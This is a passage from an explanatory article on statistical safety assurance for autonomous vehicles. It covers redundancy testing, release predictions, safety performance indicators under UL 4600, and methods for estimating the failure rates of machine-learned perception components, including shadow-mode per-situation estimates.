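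A single year could therefore distinguish these possibilities, provided an independent record shows who was there. Eighteen joint misses would be strong evidence against multiplying the two failure probabilities. A year with none would show with 95 per cent confidence that joint misses are at most about 17 times as frequent as they would be if the channels failed independently. That would support redundancy, but it wouldn't confirm that the shuttle meets its target. To get this record, the developer could have human reviewers check a sample of raw sensor data, which would need to include conflicts that neither channel had flagged.

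### Predictions and indicators

Process-based assurance is easier to test if developers publish a prediction before each release. A company might predict, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than five crashes with airbag deployment in the next 10 million miles. After 20 releases, about 19 of these predictions should have held. If the 95 per cent confidence was justified and the results were independent, four or more predictions would fail less than 2 per cent of the time. Four failures would favour the sceptics, while one or none would favour the process, at least for crashes of this severity. Good predictions of common crashes don't show that predictions of very rare ones are equally good.

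Waymo's expansion is a weak version of this test. Its injury crash rates in the five metropolitan areas range from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rates range from 1.95 to 6.71. The company argues that these results build confidence in its release process as it enters new areas. The consistent rates support this claim, but an accurate prediction of Atlanta's rate, made before the taxis arrived, would be stronger evidence than a good result alone.

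UL 4600, which Koopman helped write, calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. If the safety case claims that a taxi stops for school buses, an indicator could count illegal passes per 1,000 encounters. Too many passes would show that the claim is false, even if no child was hurt. Other indicators could track how often the car brakes late, loses track of a person it had detected, or requests help from remote staff.

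Such events are much more common than deaths, so a developer can measure them sooner. But an indicator is useful only if it changes before the accident rate does. If harsh braking increased tenfold with one release and injuries followed, the indicator would have proved useful. If serious accidents kept happening while every indicator looked normal, the sceptics would be right that the safety case had missed important hazards. An indicator for pedestrian detections would probably have looked normal just before the Cruise accident.

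### How far down do estimates of the network itself reach?

Other researchers estimate the failure probability of the learned component directly. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a classifier gets a random input from real use wrong. Their method divides the possible inputs into small cells in which the right answer should stay the same. It then estimates how often the network misclassifies inputs within each cell and how often each cell occurs in use. In simplified form,

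probability of a wrong answer = Σ (share of use in the cell) · (chance of a wrong answer within the cell).

This method turns local robustness tests into a reliability estimate for the whole network. Dong and colleagues tried it on standard data sets, simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. It still depends on sampling. If testers find no errors in 3 million samples from a cell, they can claim that the chance of an error there is less than one in a million, but they also have to know how often inputs fall in that cell. The estimate is per classification, so engineers need a further argument to convert it into dangerous failures per hour.

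Evidence about components may be most useful as a starting point for other methods. Dong and colleagues propose using it as the prior belief in a Bayesian assessment of the whole vehicle. A developer could test this by estimating a network's error probability before deployment and comparing it with the error rate on the road. Agreement across several networks would support building the safety case on such evidence. If the error rate on the road were repeatedly ten times the estimate, assessors would have to discount the method.

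*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses field data instead. It proposes running a learned component in "shadow mode", where it processes real sensor data but can't affect the vehicle. The method divides the operational design domain into situations and keeps a separate failure estimate for each. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. When the system can't identify the current situation with certainty, the method divides each result among the likely ones.

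After n successes and no failures in one situation, with failure and success equally likely at the start, the method's expected failure probability is

1 / (n + 2).

This is an average, so it is less cautious than a 95 per cent bound, but an expected failure probability of 10⁻⁸ still requires 100 million successes. If engineers weight eight situations by how often they occur, and none has produced a failure, the overall estimate is roughly 8/n, where n is the total number of observations across all eight. Reaching 10⁻⁸ then requires about 800 million observations. With one conflict an hour, the fleet of 100 shuttles would need about 1,800 years to collect them, and even the fleet of 4,000 vehicles would need 46 years.

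The separate estimates are still useful long before that. Suppose a detector has seen a million pedestrians without a miss, but only 98 on wet, windy nights. A pooled estimate would be about one miss in a million, while the estimate for wet, windy nights would be one in 100, which shows the operator where evidence is missing. Herd and colleagues argue that pooled estimates hide such gaps.

Whether this helps the systems argument depends on how the failures are distributed. If nearly all occur in a few situations that the vehicle can recognise, the operator can suspend the service in those situations or rely on a guard designed for them. If the failures are spread thinly across ordinary conditions, or depend on a factor the engineers didn't use to define the situations, no such restriction will remove them.
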